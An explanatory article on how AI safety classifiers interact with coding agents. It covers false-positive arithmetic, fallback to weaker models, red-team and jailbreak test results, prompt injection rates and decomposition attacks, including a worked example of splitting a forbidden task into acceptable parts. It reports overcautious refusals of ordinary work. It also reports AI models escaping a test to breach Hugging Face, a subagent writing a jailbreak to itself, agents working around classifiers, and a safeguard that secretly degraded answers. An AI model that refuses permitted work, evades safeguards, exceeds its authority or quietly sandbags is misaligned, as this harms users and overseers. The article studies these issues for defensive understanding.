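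Another outside partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the UK institute got answers within hours using an attack it had developed itself. A perfect score against known attacks therefore doesn't reliably predict what a determined tester can do.

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems. By June 5, 2026, participants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Two attempts succeeded on individual tasks, both of them simpler and with more legitimate uses. A private competition received 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak.

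These results don't show that the safeguards miss two harmful requests in 100,000. Many attempts came from the same people repeatedly trying the same few tasks, and some attempts were surely poor. The public participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private competition used Fable 5, but it was brief and open only to people Anthropic had verified.

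In an internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task. The attacker was built on a version of Opus 4.7 that would not refuse. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5, all with their usual safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that earlier models could usually do, so inability is unlikely to explain the drop. Still, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, got an attack on a Firefox vulnerability past the Fable-style safeguards on Opus 4.8 after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version.

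In July, Anthropic reported similar results for Opus 5, whose safeguards block much the same things as Fable 5's but allow searching source code for vulnerabilities. Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours and found no new universal jailbreak. 10a Labs completed no tasks in 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 for false positives, using real cyber-related traffic from older Opus models. A language model picked out the sessions that were purely defensive. Opus 5 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, while flagging nearly as large a share of harmful examples. This is better evidence about honest users than any of the attack tests, but it depends on the language model's judgment of what counts as defensive. Any defensive session that the model mistook for an attack would be missing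 from the sample.

All these figures reflect the models and classifiers at the time of testing. Fable 5 got a new classifier when it returned in July, after the June tests. Anthropic says that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions and found them extremely strong. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which match or exceed Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests, so a successful jailbreak of the newer models could give an attacker more capability.

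### Calls, sessions and completed tasks

A classifier's error rate on agent work depends on whether you count calls, runs or unfinished jobs. Suppose 1,000 shop owners each run the same security check, with 52 calls per run, and a classifier wrongly flags 52 of the 52,000 calls. Its error rate per call is 0.1%. If each flag falls in a different run, the classifier interrupts 52 runs, or 5.2%. If a weaker model takes over and finishes 39 of the interrupted jobs, 13 of the 1,000 owners, or 1.3%, don't get their security check.

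A common way to get from calls to sessions is to assume that errors are independent. With an error rate $p$ per call and $n$ calls, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of calls will wrongly flag at least one call in about 5% of 52-call sessions. At an error rate of 1% per call, that rises to about 41%. But errors within a session are rarely independent. Each call repeats most of the text of the one before, so a phrase that triggers the classifier once may trigger it again. At the 0.1% rate, 1,000 sessions would produce about 52 wrong flags. If each affected session had 13 of them, only four sessions, or 0.4%, would be affected.

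Anthropic's prompt injection tests show how strongly errors can cluster. Prompt injection is a different danger from misuse, but the tests count errors by both attempt and scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.41% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 with added safeguards. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about 56% of the scenarios would have had at least one, but only 11 of the 40 (28%) did.

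Counting scenarios instead of attempts can change which system looks better. Without the added safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded, in 8 of the 40 scenarios. So the safeguards seem to help slightly by the first measure but to do harm by the second. Anthropic found that the increase in scenarios could easily be due to chance.

Academic studies differ on units too. *AgentDoG* (2026) had most guard models judge a run turn by turn and counted the whole run as unsafe if the guard flagged any of the agent's responses to the user. *DreamGuard* (2026) similarly counted a single intervention anywhere in a run as a detection if the run was harmful and a false positive if it was harmless. Under such a rule, longer runs give a guard more chances both to catch harm and to raise a false alarm. A flag in a harmful run also earns full credit even if it lands on a harmless step or comes after the damage.

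*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete agent runs, labels each run safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps, so it cannot reveal such lucky or late detections. Scoring individual steps doesn't always reveal them either. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* gave every step in a trace the same label and still came second on a step-based score. The paper states that this result does not reflect any ability to find the unsafe step.

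The timing of flags also matters in production. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, but the flags came late. The safeguards would look much less accurate in a count of individual turns up to the first flag, because they let most of those turns through. Whether that is good enough depends on what an attacker can do before the flag. Someone building a browser attack may get very little done by then, but someone committing a simpler crime could already have finished.

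SecurityWeek reported that, in early data from ordinary use, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. This figure doesn't give the rate of mistaken blocks, because the remaining sessions include justified blocks as well as mistakes, and a session could be one question or a day of agent work. The overall figure can also hide problems in particular fields. In a small test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, all of them in biology, chemistry or medicine.

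For the shop owner, the most useful figure would be the share of honest tasks that an agent finishes correctly with the safeguards on, compared with the share when they're off. Task completion is a less adequate measure for attacks, because an attacker can benefit from a partly completed one. The UK institute's testers got several malicious steps out of Fable 5 without reliably completing a long task, and counting only completed tasks would score most of those runs as successes for the safeguards.

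## Why do harmless agent runs set off safeguards?

Safeguards stop harmless agent runs mostly because an agent's calls contain a lot of text about risky subjects and very little about why someone wants the work done. Some blocks happen because a developer has deliberately blocked a whole subject for a while. Because agents make many calls, an error that almost never affects a chat can affect a large share of long runs.

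A safety classifier or the model itself can stop an agent, and users tend to call both a refusal. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a call, the API returns a refusal with a category, according to Anthropic's system card. When the model declines, it writes an ordinary reply. Explaining the task better may get the model to do it, but may make no difference to a classifier that covers the whole subject.

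### Text the user never wrote

On June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, Mike Famulare reported that Claude Code had switched him to the weaker Opus 4.8 after he typed only "hello!". Famulare is a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes his bug report, number 66657 in Claude Code's public issue list. The switch came on the first turn of "essentially every session", before the agent had read a file or used a tool.

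*Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells automated code review, gives more of Famulare's analysis. He saw the fallback in six sessions in a row and concluded that the classifier was scoring Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions. He had connected Claude Code to outside data through MCP, a common standard for giving models tools, and one of his MCP servers was named IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. A classifier looking for biology could plausibly mistake that name for a biology request.

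I think a reader should treat this as a good guess.

 

Famulare's explanation fits what Anthropic has disclosed, because the checks cover content from connected services and the launch version blocked nearly all biology. If Claude Code's standard instructions were the whole cause, "hello" would have failed for everyone, so something in his own setup or account must have contributed. But Hyrax doesn't describe any run with the servers disconnected or renamed. If giving the disease database a neutral name had stopped the fallbacks, that would have been strong evidence for his explanation.

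Such a trigger would be present throughout an agent's run. If the ceramics shop's developer had connected a tool named "exploit-search", the name would be there even while the agent corrected a typo on the checkout page.

### Harmless questions on a sensitive topic

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test by seconds0, shows how much the topic alone can matter. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5, each in a separate Claude Code session with the same instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so the harness wasn't what prevented Fable 5 from answering.

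| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
| --- | ---: |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. School biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, though with fifteen questions per subject the difference could be due to chance.

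Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so blocking the harmless giraffe question was correct under that rule. A more accurate classifier trained on the same rule would have blocked it too, so Anthropic had to change the rule.

The clean result for computer security doesn't tell us much about coding agents. It came from exam questions about security concepts, whereas Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers to catch exploitation and other offensive tasks. Agents work with code and commands, which more closely resemble those tasks. In July, it-daily's *False Positives* reported that Fable 5 blocked requests or fell back to an older model when project files or prompts contained words such as "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". In some cases, even a request to find unused lines of code caused a switch to Opus.

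Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword that marks code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. The reports only describe what the blocked projects had in common, so they don't establish whether words like this triggered the safeguards. The trigger may instead have been direct memory manipulation, which low-level code shares with many exploits.

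The exam test can't settle whether Famulare was right about "hello", even though it also ran through Claude Code. All 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics got through, which suggests that Claude Code's usual standing text was not enough to cause a block. But Famulare also suspected the names of his own tool servers, and no servers like his are mentioned in the test. The biology results don't support him either, because the classifier could have blocked those questions for their content alone. Testing his diagnosis would require running the same 45 questions through the same classifier, with and without the epidemiology servers connected.

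### Instructions that leave out the reason

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, asked it to start a subagent that would look for "bugs, edge cases, and security issues" in the user's own static website. The subagent immediately refused, saying that its safety guidelines prohibited "vulnerability finding, scanning, or analysis on concrete targets", according to the user's post on Google's developer forum, *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*. The user only wanted it to find problems like missing imports and unhandled exceptions.

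The first-person explanation suggests that the model itself declined. A classifier block would more likely have produced an error message or a switch to another model.

The orchestrator may have caused the refusal by dropping context from the user's request. The user had made clear that the code was their own and that security was only one of several concerns. If the orchestrator shortened this to "scan the project for vulnerabilities", the subagent couldn't have known either fact. But the post doesn't include the instruction the subagent received. The subagent could also have had a standing rule against looking for vulnerabilities in any real code, in which case it might have refused the user's full request too. Giving the subagent the user's exact words would help show which explanation is right.

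If missing context is the problem, the orchestrator can easily fix it by adding a sentence about who owns the code and what the findings are for. An orchestrator working for a thief can add the same sentence, so a model should not accept it for every kind of work. But whether the claim is true hardly matters when the task is finding missing imports on a static website.

### Evidence of a real attack

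Defenders often need a model to read the same material that safeguards are meant to detect. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* explains that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test OpenAI was running with its cyber safeguards turned off. Hugging Face did not know this when it began investigating.

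The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. In a later write-up, which PromptArmor quotes, Hugging Face named Claude Opus and Fable and said they had refused "a large part of that work".

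Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials left the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the switch drew more attention than the attack.

Hugging Face's accounts don't show whether classifiers or the models themselves stopped each request. Classifiers are the more likely cause for Fable, because the underlying model rarely refused permitted cyber work in Anthropic's tests. The blocks also seem to go beyond Anthropic's published rules, which treat such work as benign.

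Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack commands themselves, so renaming a tool would not have helped. The clearest sign of a harmless purpose was the request for a timeline, which took up a few lines among thousands. Classifiers that can catch a short harmful passage in a long text will also pick out an attack string in a server log. Developers can't exempt everything that looks like a log, because an attacker could paste in someone else's exploit, call it evidence and ask for an explanation detailed enough to rebuild the exploit.

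*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the incident to argue that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage. The "penalty" is the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders can lose time this way, but weaker evidence about attackers, since the attacking models had no cyber safeguards only because their developer had removed them for a test. Criminals can choose open models, but Anthropic's misuse reports show that some still use Claude. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

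Agents can also write text that looks like an attack when their input contains no attack. A Claude Opus 4.8 subagent was told to read a project's open issues and change nothing, but it instead wrote a jailbreak addressed to itself, then stopped without acting on it. No classifier blocked it, but one that looks for jailbreaks would have had good reason to flag the text, even though the user had only asked for a list of issues.

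### Hundreds of calls

If each harmless call has a probability $p$ of being wrongly flagged and errors are independent, a harmless run of $n$ calls has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of at least one wrong flag. The table extends this calculation from the 52-call check of the web shop to two longer runs.

| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | 52 calls | 500 calls | 5,000 calls |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1% | 41% | 99% | almost 100% |
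| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of wrong flags per run. A run ten times as long therefore needs one-tenth the error rate to keep the same result. To interrupt only 1% of harmless 500-call runs, a classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one call in 50,000.

Small tests often miss rare errors. If Fable 5's classifiers had wrongly flagged 1% of questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, a 45-question test would still have had a 64% chance of producing no blocks. Yet at that rate, nearly every 500-call run would hit at least one block.

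An average over sessions can also hide how often agent runs are interrupted. Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) objects that Anthropic's launch figure, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, applies to chats. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sessions are chats with five calls each and the other 50 are agent runs with 500 calls each. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of calls, it would interrupt about 5 chats and 20 agent runs. That is about 2.5% of all sessions but 39% of the agent runs.

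OpenAI has similarly warned that the safeguards on its Astra model may mistakenly flag legitimate work, including "tasks in which an agent is running for an extended period" and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity (quoted in Kelly, *Claude Fable 5.1*).

The 39% figure assumes that errors are independent, but they cluster by user and by topic. Famulare got a fallback in all six sessions. In the exam test, the classifiers blocked 36% of all questions but none of the 45 questions in three of the subjects. If every question had carried the same 36% risk, the chance of all 45 getting through would have been about one in 500 million.

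When a classifier's errors cluster in certain runs, applying the formula to its average error rate overstates how many harmless runs it will interrupt, sometimes by a lot. Suppose 1,000 people each start a harmless 500-call run, and 20 of the runs are about infectious diseases. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of the calls in those 20 runs and none in the others. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it interrupts only 20 runs, or 2%.

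The 20 people can still expect trouble almost every time they run an agent, and retrying is less likely to help them. If errors were fully independent, retrying a wrongly blocked call would work 999 times out of 1,000, but Famulare kept getting the same result in new sessions.

### Anthropic's reasons for accepting false positives

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company said that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for people whose work has nothing to do with biology.

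Anthropic also considered false negatives much worse than false positives. After a false positive, the user gets an answer from a less capable model, while a false negative in biology could contribute to a catastrophe. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Harmful biology and ordinary research can also be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash.

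This argument is strong where fallback works smoothly. Without the launch of Fable 5, a biologist would have been using Opus 4.8, so getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead is a small loss. The argument is weaker for agents that developers run through the API, where a blocked request gets no answer by default. Developers can set up a fallback, but they have to know they need one.

The day after the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that the safeguards were too stringent, Claburn reported. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks came about two months after the launch. The cut suggests that many of the early blocks were unnecessary for safety, though it doesn't show that Anthropic could have avoided them in June without delaying the launch.

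Openness about safeguards can also increase false positives. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that made its answers less effective when it detected work on competing frontier models. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard's interventions visible. Users could then tell when it had affected their work, but so could people testing ways to evade it. Anthropic warned that the change would make the safeguard easier to get around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

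### The effect of later updates

For the biology update of August 7, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many harmful requests got through before or after the update.

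Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the resulting 85% cut in fallbacks more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The cut should help with the giraffe question but may not help an agent doing drug research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback after the August update, and Fable 5.1 continues to send life-science research and development to Opus models.

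Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with changes to the cyber safeguards. Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a new rule that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier did not necessarily become 60% more accurate. In the web shop, the checkout subagent could now look for flaws in the source code, but the login subagent's penetration testing would still go to an Opus model.

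A 60% drop in interventions per session can reduce the share of interrupted runs by much less than 60%. If errors were independent and the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.04% per call, the share of 500-call runs with at least one wrong flag would fall from 39% to 18%. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, the share would only fall from 99% to 87%. At those higher rates, users would see far fewer interruptions but still rarely finish a long run without one.

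Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 give some idea of how much safeguards still lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. When cyber safeguards intervened on Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 completed the task, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

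False positives may remain a bigger problem for coding agents in cybersecurity than in other areas. An Anthropic help page lists biology, distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model) and frontier model development as the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not on the list. Anthropic charges for requests that classifiers in those three categories block before any output, but not for requests blocked at that stage in other categories.

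## What happens when a safeguard stops an agent in the middle of a task?

A block can end an agent's run, pause it until a person steps in, or hand it to a weaker model. The outcome depends mostly on the product the agent runs in and how its developer set it up.

According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, when a safeguard stops a request in the company's apps, the request automatically falls back to another model. Developers whose software calls Fable 5 through the API have to arrange fallback themselves, either by writing code that retries on another model or by asking Anthropic's servers to do so. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and users can't turn this off.

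| Response | When it happens | Effect on an unattended run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal with a category | On the API, unless the developer has set up a fallback | The call gives no usable answer, and the harness has to decide what to do next. |
| Hard error | In a June 2026 test that ran Claude Code from a script | The script or the whole run may stop. |
| Fallback | In the apps by default, and on the API if the developer turns it on | The run continues on a weaker model. |
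| Pause | In the apps, if the user has turned off automatic switching | The run waits until a person edits the message or sends it to another model. |

### Refusals, errors and pauses

Software can easily miss a refusal. Anthropic's developer guide warns that the API returns a refusal as a successful response, so tools that check for errors don't detect it. The response may also be empty, and a harness that checks only whether the call succeeded could treat it as finished work.

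A hard error is easier to notice, but it can stop more than the blocked call. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the test with exam questions, blocks appeared as error messages about Anthropic's usage policy. According to the write-up, one such error in a subagent can halt its parent session. This is plausible, but the test couldn't observe it because each question ran in its own session.

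Pausing the task gives the user the most control, but it works badly when the user is away. According to Anthropic's help page, the user can edit the blocked message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. If the pause comes while the shop owner is making dinner, she may return to an unfinished security check.

### Handing the task to a weaker model

Fallback lets a run finish without anyone's help, but it can affect more than the flagged call. On the API, later calls in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they also have fallback enabled. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again, but one flagged call can cause many harmless ones to be handled by a weaker model.

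Claude models reason privately before they answer. When the weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over from Fable 5.1, the API removes Fable's reasoning because Opus can't read it. Opus still has the earlier commands and their results, but it may have to work out again why Fable chose those commands. If the classifier stops a streamed reply partway through, Opus receives only the text written so far, without any tool requests.

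Fallback can also fail. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too. If Opus is overloaded or the developer has reached a usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. A large team of agents working on similar material could reach that limit, because many of them may fall back at once. Requests for the model to reproduce its private reasoning have no recommended fallback, so if a harness asks every subagent to fill in a "reasoning" field, the safeguard could block all of them.

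The weaker model may also be easier to hijack. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a prompt injection test in which an automated attacker targeted a coding agent. Without extra protection, 9.77% of attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 had taken over, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A stronger attacker succeeded far more often, but again only against Opus 4.8.

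The attacks that trigger the cyber classifier may differ from those that don't, which could explain part of this gap. On another prompt injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 and its fallback models did about equally well. Still, a safeguard against misuse by users can make an honest user's agent easier for outsiders to take over. In the web shop, the log subagent would be especially exposed because it reads text that strangers send to the server.

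### A blocked login subagent

Suppose a classifier blocks the login subagent on the twelfth of its eighteen calls, just before it tests the password-reset page. If the shop owner uses Claude Code with its default settings, this subagent moves to Opus 4.8. The orchestrator and the other three subagents stay on Fable 5, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. The login subagent finishes its tests and sends the orchestrator only a report, which may not show that two models did the work.

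Suppose the shop's developer has built a harness on the API and turned on fallback only for the orchestrator's calls. Subagents don't inherit that setting, so the login subagent gets a refusal. A well-built harness reports to the orchestrator that a safeguard stopped the subagent, and the orchestrator has to decide what to do.

It could halt the whole job, which makes sense when the remaining work depends on the blocked part. Here, the other three subagents don't need the login tests, so halting everything would lose the owner those subagents' results for no good reason.

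The orchestrator could retry, but Bricken and colleagues warn that sending the same conversation again usually brings another refusal. It could instead start a new login subagent with the same instruction and an empty history, though that subagent might repeat the first eleven calls and hit the same block.

The orchestrator could also write the summary from the results it has. This may be the best choice, provided it tells the owner plainly that the agents did not test the password-reset page. A sentence like "no serious problems found" would be true of the finished tests but would mislead her about the shop. If the harness passed on the refusal as an empty report, the orchestrator might not detect that something was missing.

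Finally, the orchestrator could reword the instruction and try again.

### Innocent rewording and deliberate probing

Rewording a blocked request is often reasonable. The orchestrator could add the owner's reason, which it had left out. It could also ask for less, such as having the subagent only read the login page's source code, which Fable 5.1 allows, and leave the running site alone. Anthropic advises people to edit a blocked message before trying again.

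Someone probing the safeguard does much the same thing. They send a request and, if the classifier blocks it, reword it until a version gets through. In both cases, Anthropic sees a blocked request followed by a similar one in milder words. The new version may also include a claim of permission that a classifier can't check.

After a block, it helps to check whether the orchestrator changed the task or only its wording. If the subagent now reads code instead of attacking the login page, the orchestrator has respected the block, but running the same commands under the name "quality check" only hides the task. Even then, the user may be innocent, because an orchestrator told to finish the job may treat a block like any other error to work around. A new subagent also starts without the blocked conversation, so its calls don't include the earlier wording for comparison.

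The number of attempts is another clue, since an automated attack may need a great many. Anthropic charges for some refused requests in order to disrupt attacks on that scale. But it doesn't charge for requests blocked on cybersecurity grounds before any output, so the charges do little to discourage probing of the classifier that stopped the login subagent.

Anthropic's internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in under 0.01% of monitored completions. This isn't the rate among agents that had been blocked.

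### The dispute over hidden limits

People probing a safeguard learn less about it if its interventions are hidden. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5's original limits on frontier model development, which covered work such as building the systems that train large models. It could weaken an answer by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or adjusting a small part of the model.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The launch announcement didn't mention the limits.

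Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It also had a practical reason for hiding the limits. Anthropic later said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticizes the policy but accepts that secrecy probably makes jailbreaks harder. Many automated attacks improve a prompt step by step based on whether the classifier blocks it, and a slightly worse answer gives the attacker much less information than a block does. The UK AI Security Institute had published an attack of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers.

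A hidden limit gives an honest user less information to work with. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as a cover for monopoly.

According to the post on silent safeguards, users also can't report false positives they don't know about, and such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Safety researchers couldn't tell whether the limits covered their own work, much of which resembles frontier model development, and some hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

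These objections are even stronger for unattended agents. After a visible refusal, an orchestrator can report the gap or try another model. But if an agent quietly writes worse training code, later steps build on it and nobody knows to check. One question in the post is why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards too, if secrecy works better. One possible reason is that a hidden safeguard could make the login subagent in the web shop example miss an obvious security hole, and the owner would believe her shop was safe.

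Anthropic announced the change the day after the launch and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API refusals would include a reason. A commenter on the post was later switched this way while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter wrote that the work was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch.

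Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Showing users a notice doesn't address that objection. Howard proposed instead that the leading lab stop using its top model for frontier work and that everyone else have access to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

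### Benchmark scores

When a safeguard switches models during a test, the published score reflects the work of both models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, according to Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of those trials.

Fable 5 scored 84.3% with these switches. Mythos 5 scored 88%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5's average on the trials it finished alone, the trials with a switch must have averaged about 70%:

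$$\frac{84.3 - 0.791 \times 88}{0.209} \approx 70$$

That is well below Opus 4.8's average on the whole test. Changing models partway through may have hurt performance, or the classifiers may have stepped in mostly on harder tasks. Separate results for the two groups of trials would help show which explanation is right, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

The effect of the safeguards varies widely between tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Fable 5 scored 95% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. In one of the prompt injection tests that Anthropic published in September, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests to Fable 5 that got a valid response, so the result listed for Fable 5 mostly describes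 Opus 4.8.

To compare scores fairly, readers need to know which safeguards were on and how often another model took over. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. Testers who use Inspect can publish that fallback rate next to the score.

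## How does dividing a task hide a harmful purpose?

Someone can divide a harmful task into parts that are each acceptable, have a model do them separately, and combine the results. A safeguard that judges one part at a time can be right about every part and still allow the whole task. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested it on seven agents. Six of them refused at least 88% of a set of harmful tasks, but less than 17% of the same tasks after another model had divided them.

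### Right about every part

Suppose a student wants a model to write their take-home exam essay, even though the school forbids using one. If the student asks for the essay outright, a model with a rule against cheating will decline. So the student makes five requests: an explanation of the topic, an outline, a sample paragraph on each of two points, and a smoother version of a rough text. A tutor would do any of these for an honest student, but together they produce the essay.

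Call the whole task $X$ and the parts $x_1$ to $x_n$. Let $H$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for an acceptable one. A decomposition attack is possible when

$$H(X)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad H(x_1)=H(x_2)=\dots=H(x_n)=0$$

and the results of the parts together accomplish $X$. A perfect filter for single requests would block $X$ and allow every part. It would have an error rate of zero on requests and would miss every divided task.

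A stricter filter would also block honest users, because they send the same requests. Suppose one user in 100,000 is cheating and sends all five requests, while one honest user in 100 sends any given one. If the filter has only the request for an outline, the chance that the user is cheating is about 0.1%, so blocking that request would block about 1,000 honest users for every cheat.

Even with all five requests, a filter may not be able to identify cheating, because a student doing ordinary homework may need all five kinds of help. If one honest user in 10,000 sends the whole set, the chance that someone who sends it is cheating is only about 9%. That chance would be close to 100% if honest users sent the five requests independently. Combining the requests recovers evidence that was spread across them, but not a fact that none of them contained, such as that the essay is for an exam.

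A reconstruction attack ends in a harmful reply, which an output classifier might catch. In a pure decomposition attack, the attacker combines the pieces, and no reply is harmful by itself.

### A strong model and a weak one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who can use two models. One is very capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other is a weak open model that complies but often lacks the skill. Many harmful tasks combine difficult, harmless parts with easy, harmful ones. An attacker can send the difficult parts to the strong model and the rest to the weak model.

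In a formal version of this attack, the attacker picks a model and a prompt at each turn, based on all the outputs so far, and doesn't need to jailbreak any of the models. The attacker wins if any output passes a fixed test, such as being a working malicious program, and loses if none does within a set number of turns.

In one experiment, the goal was to write a program with a deliberate security flaw. The experiment used 100 programming exercises, with three possible flaws for each. The strong model wrote a sound program, and the weak model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

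Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% of cases when it wrote the flawed program in one go and in 3.3% when it divided the work into two steps and did both itself, so dividing the work helped very little without the stronger model. The two models together succeeded in 43% of cases. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus.

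A person planned those divisions, but in another experiment the weak model did the planning. It wrote three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this raised the success rate of the open model Mixtral 8x7B from 11% to 22%. For Mistral 7B, the increase from 2% to 5% could be due to chance.

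These models are old now, and one model wrote the tasks while another graded them. But the basic problem doesn't depend on any particular model. The strong model's developer never receives the harmful part, so even a complete record of the attacker's requests to that developer would not contain it.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker may want knowledge instead of a program. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make a model produce a specific forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and can piece it together from any number of permitted answers.

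To measure how much such an attacker learns, the researchers compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer $a^*$ to a forbidden question $q$ before and after reading a collection of answers $h$:

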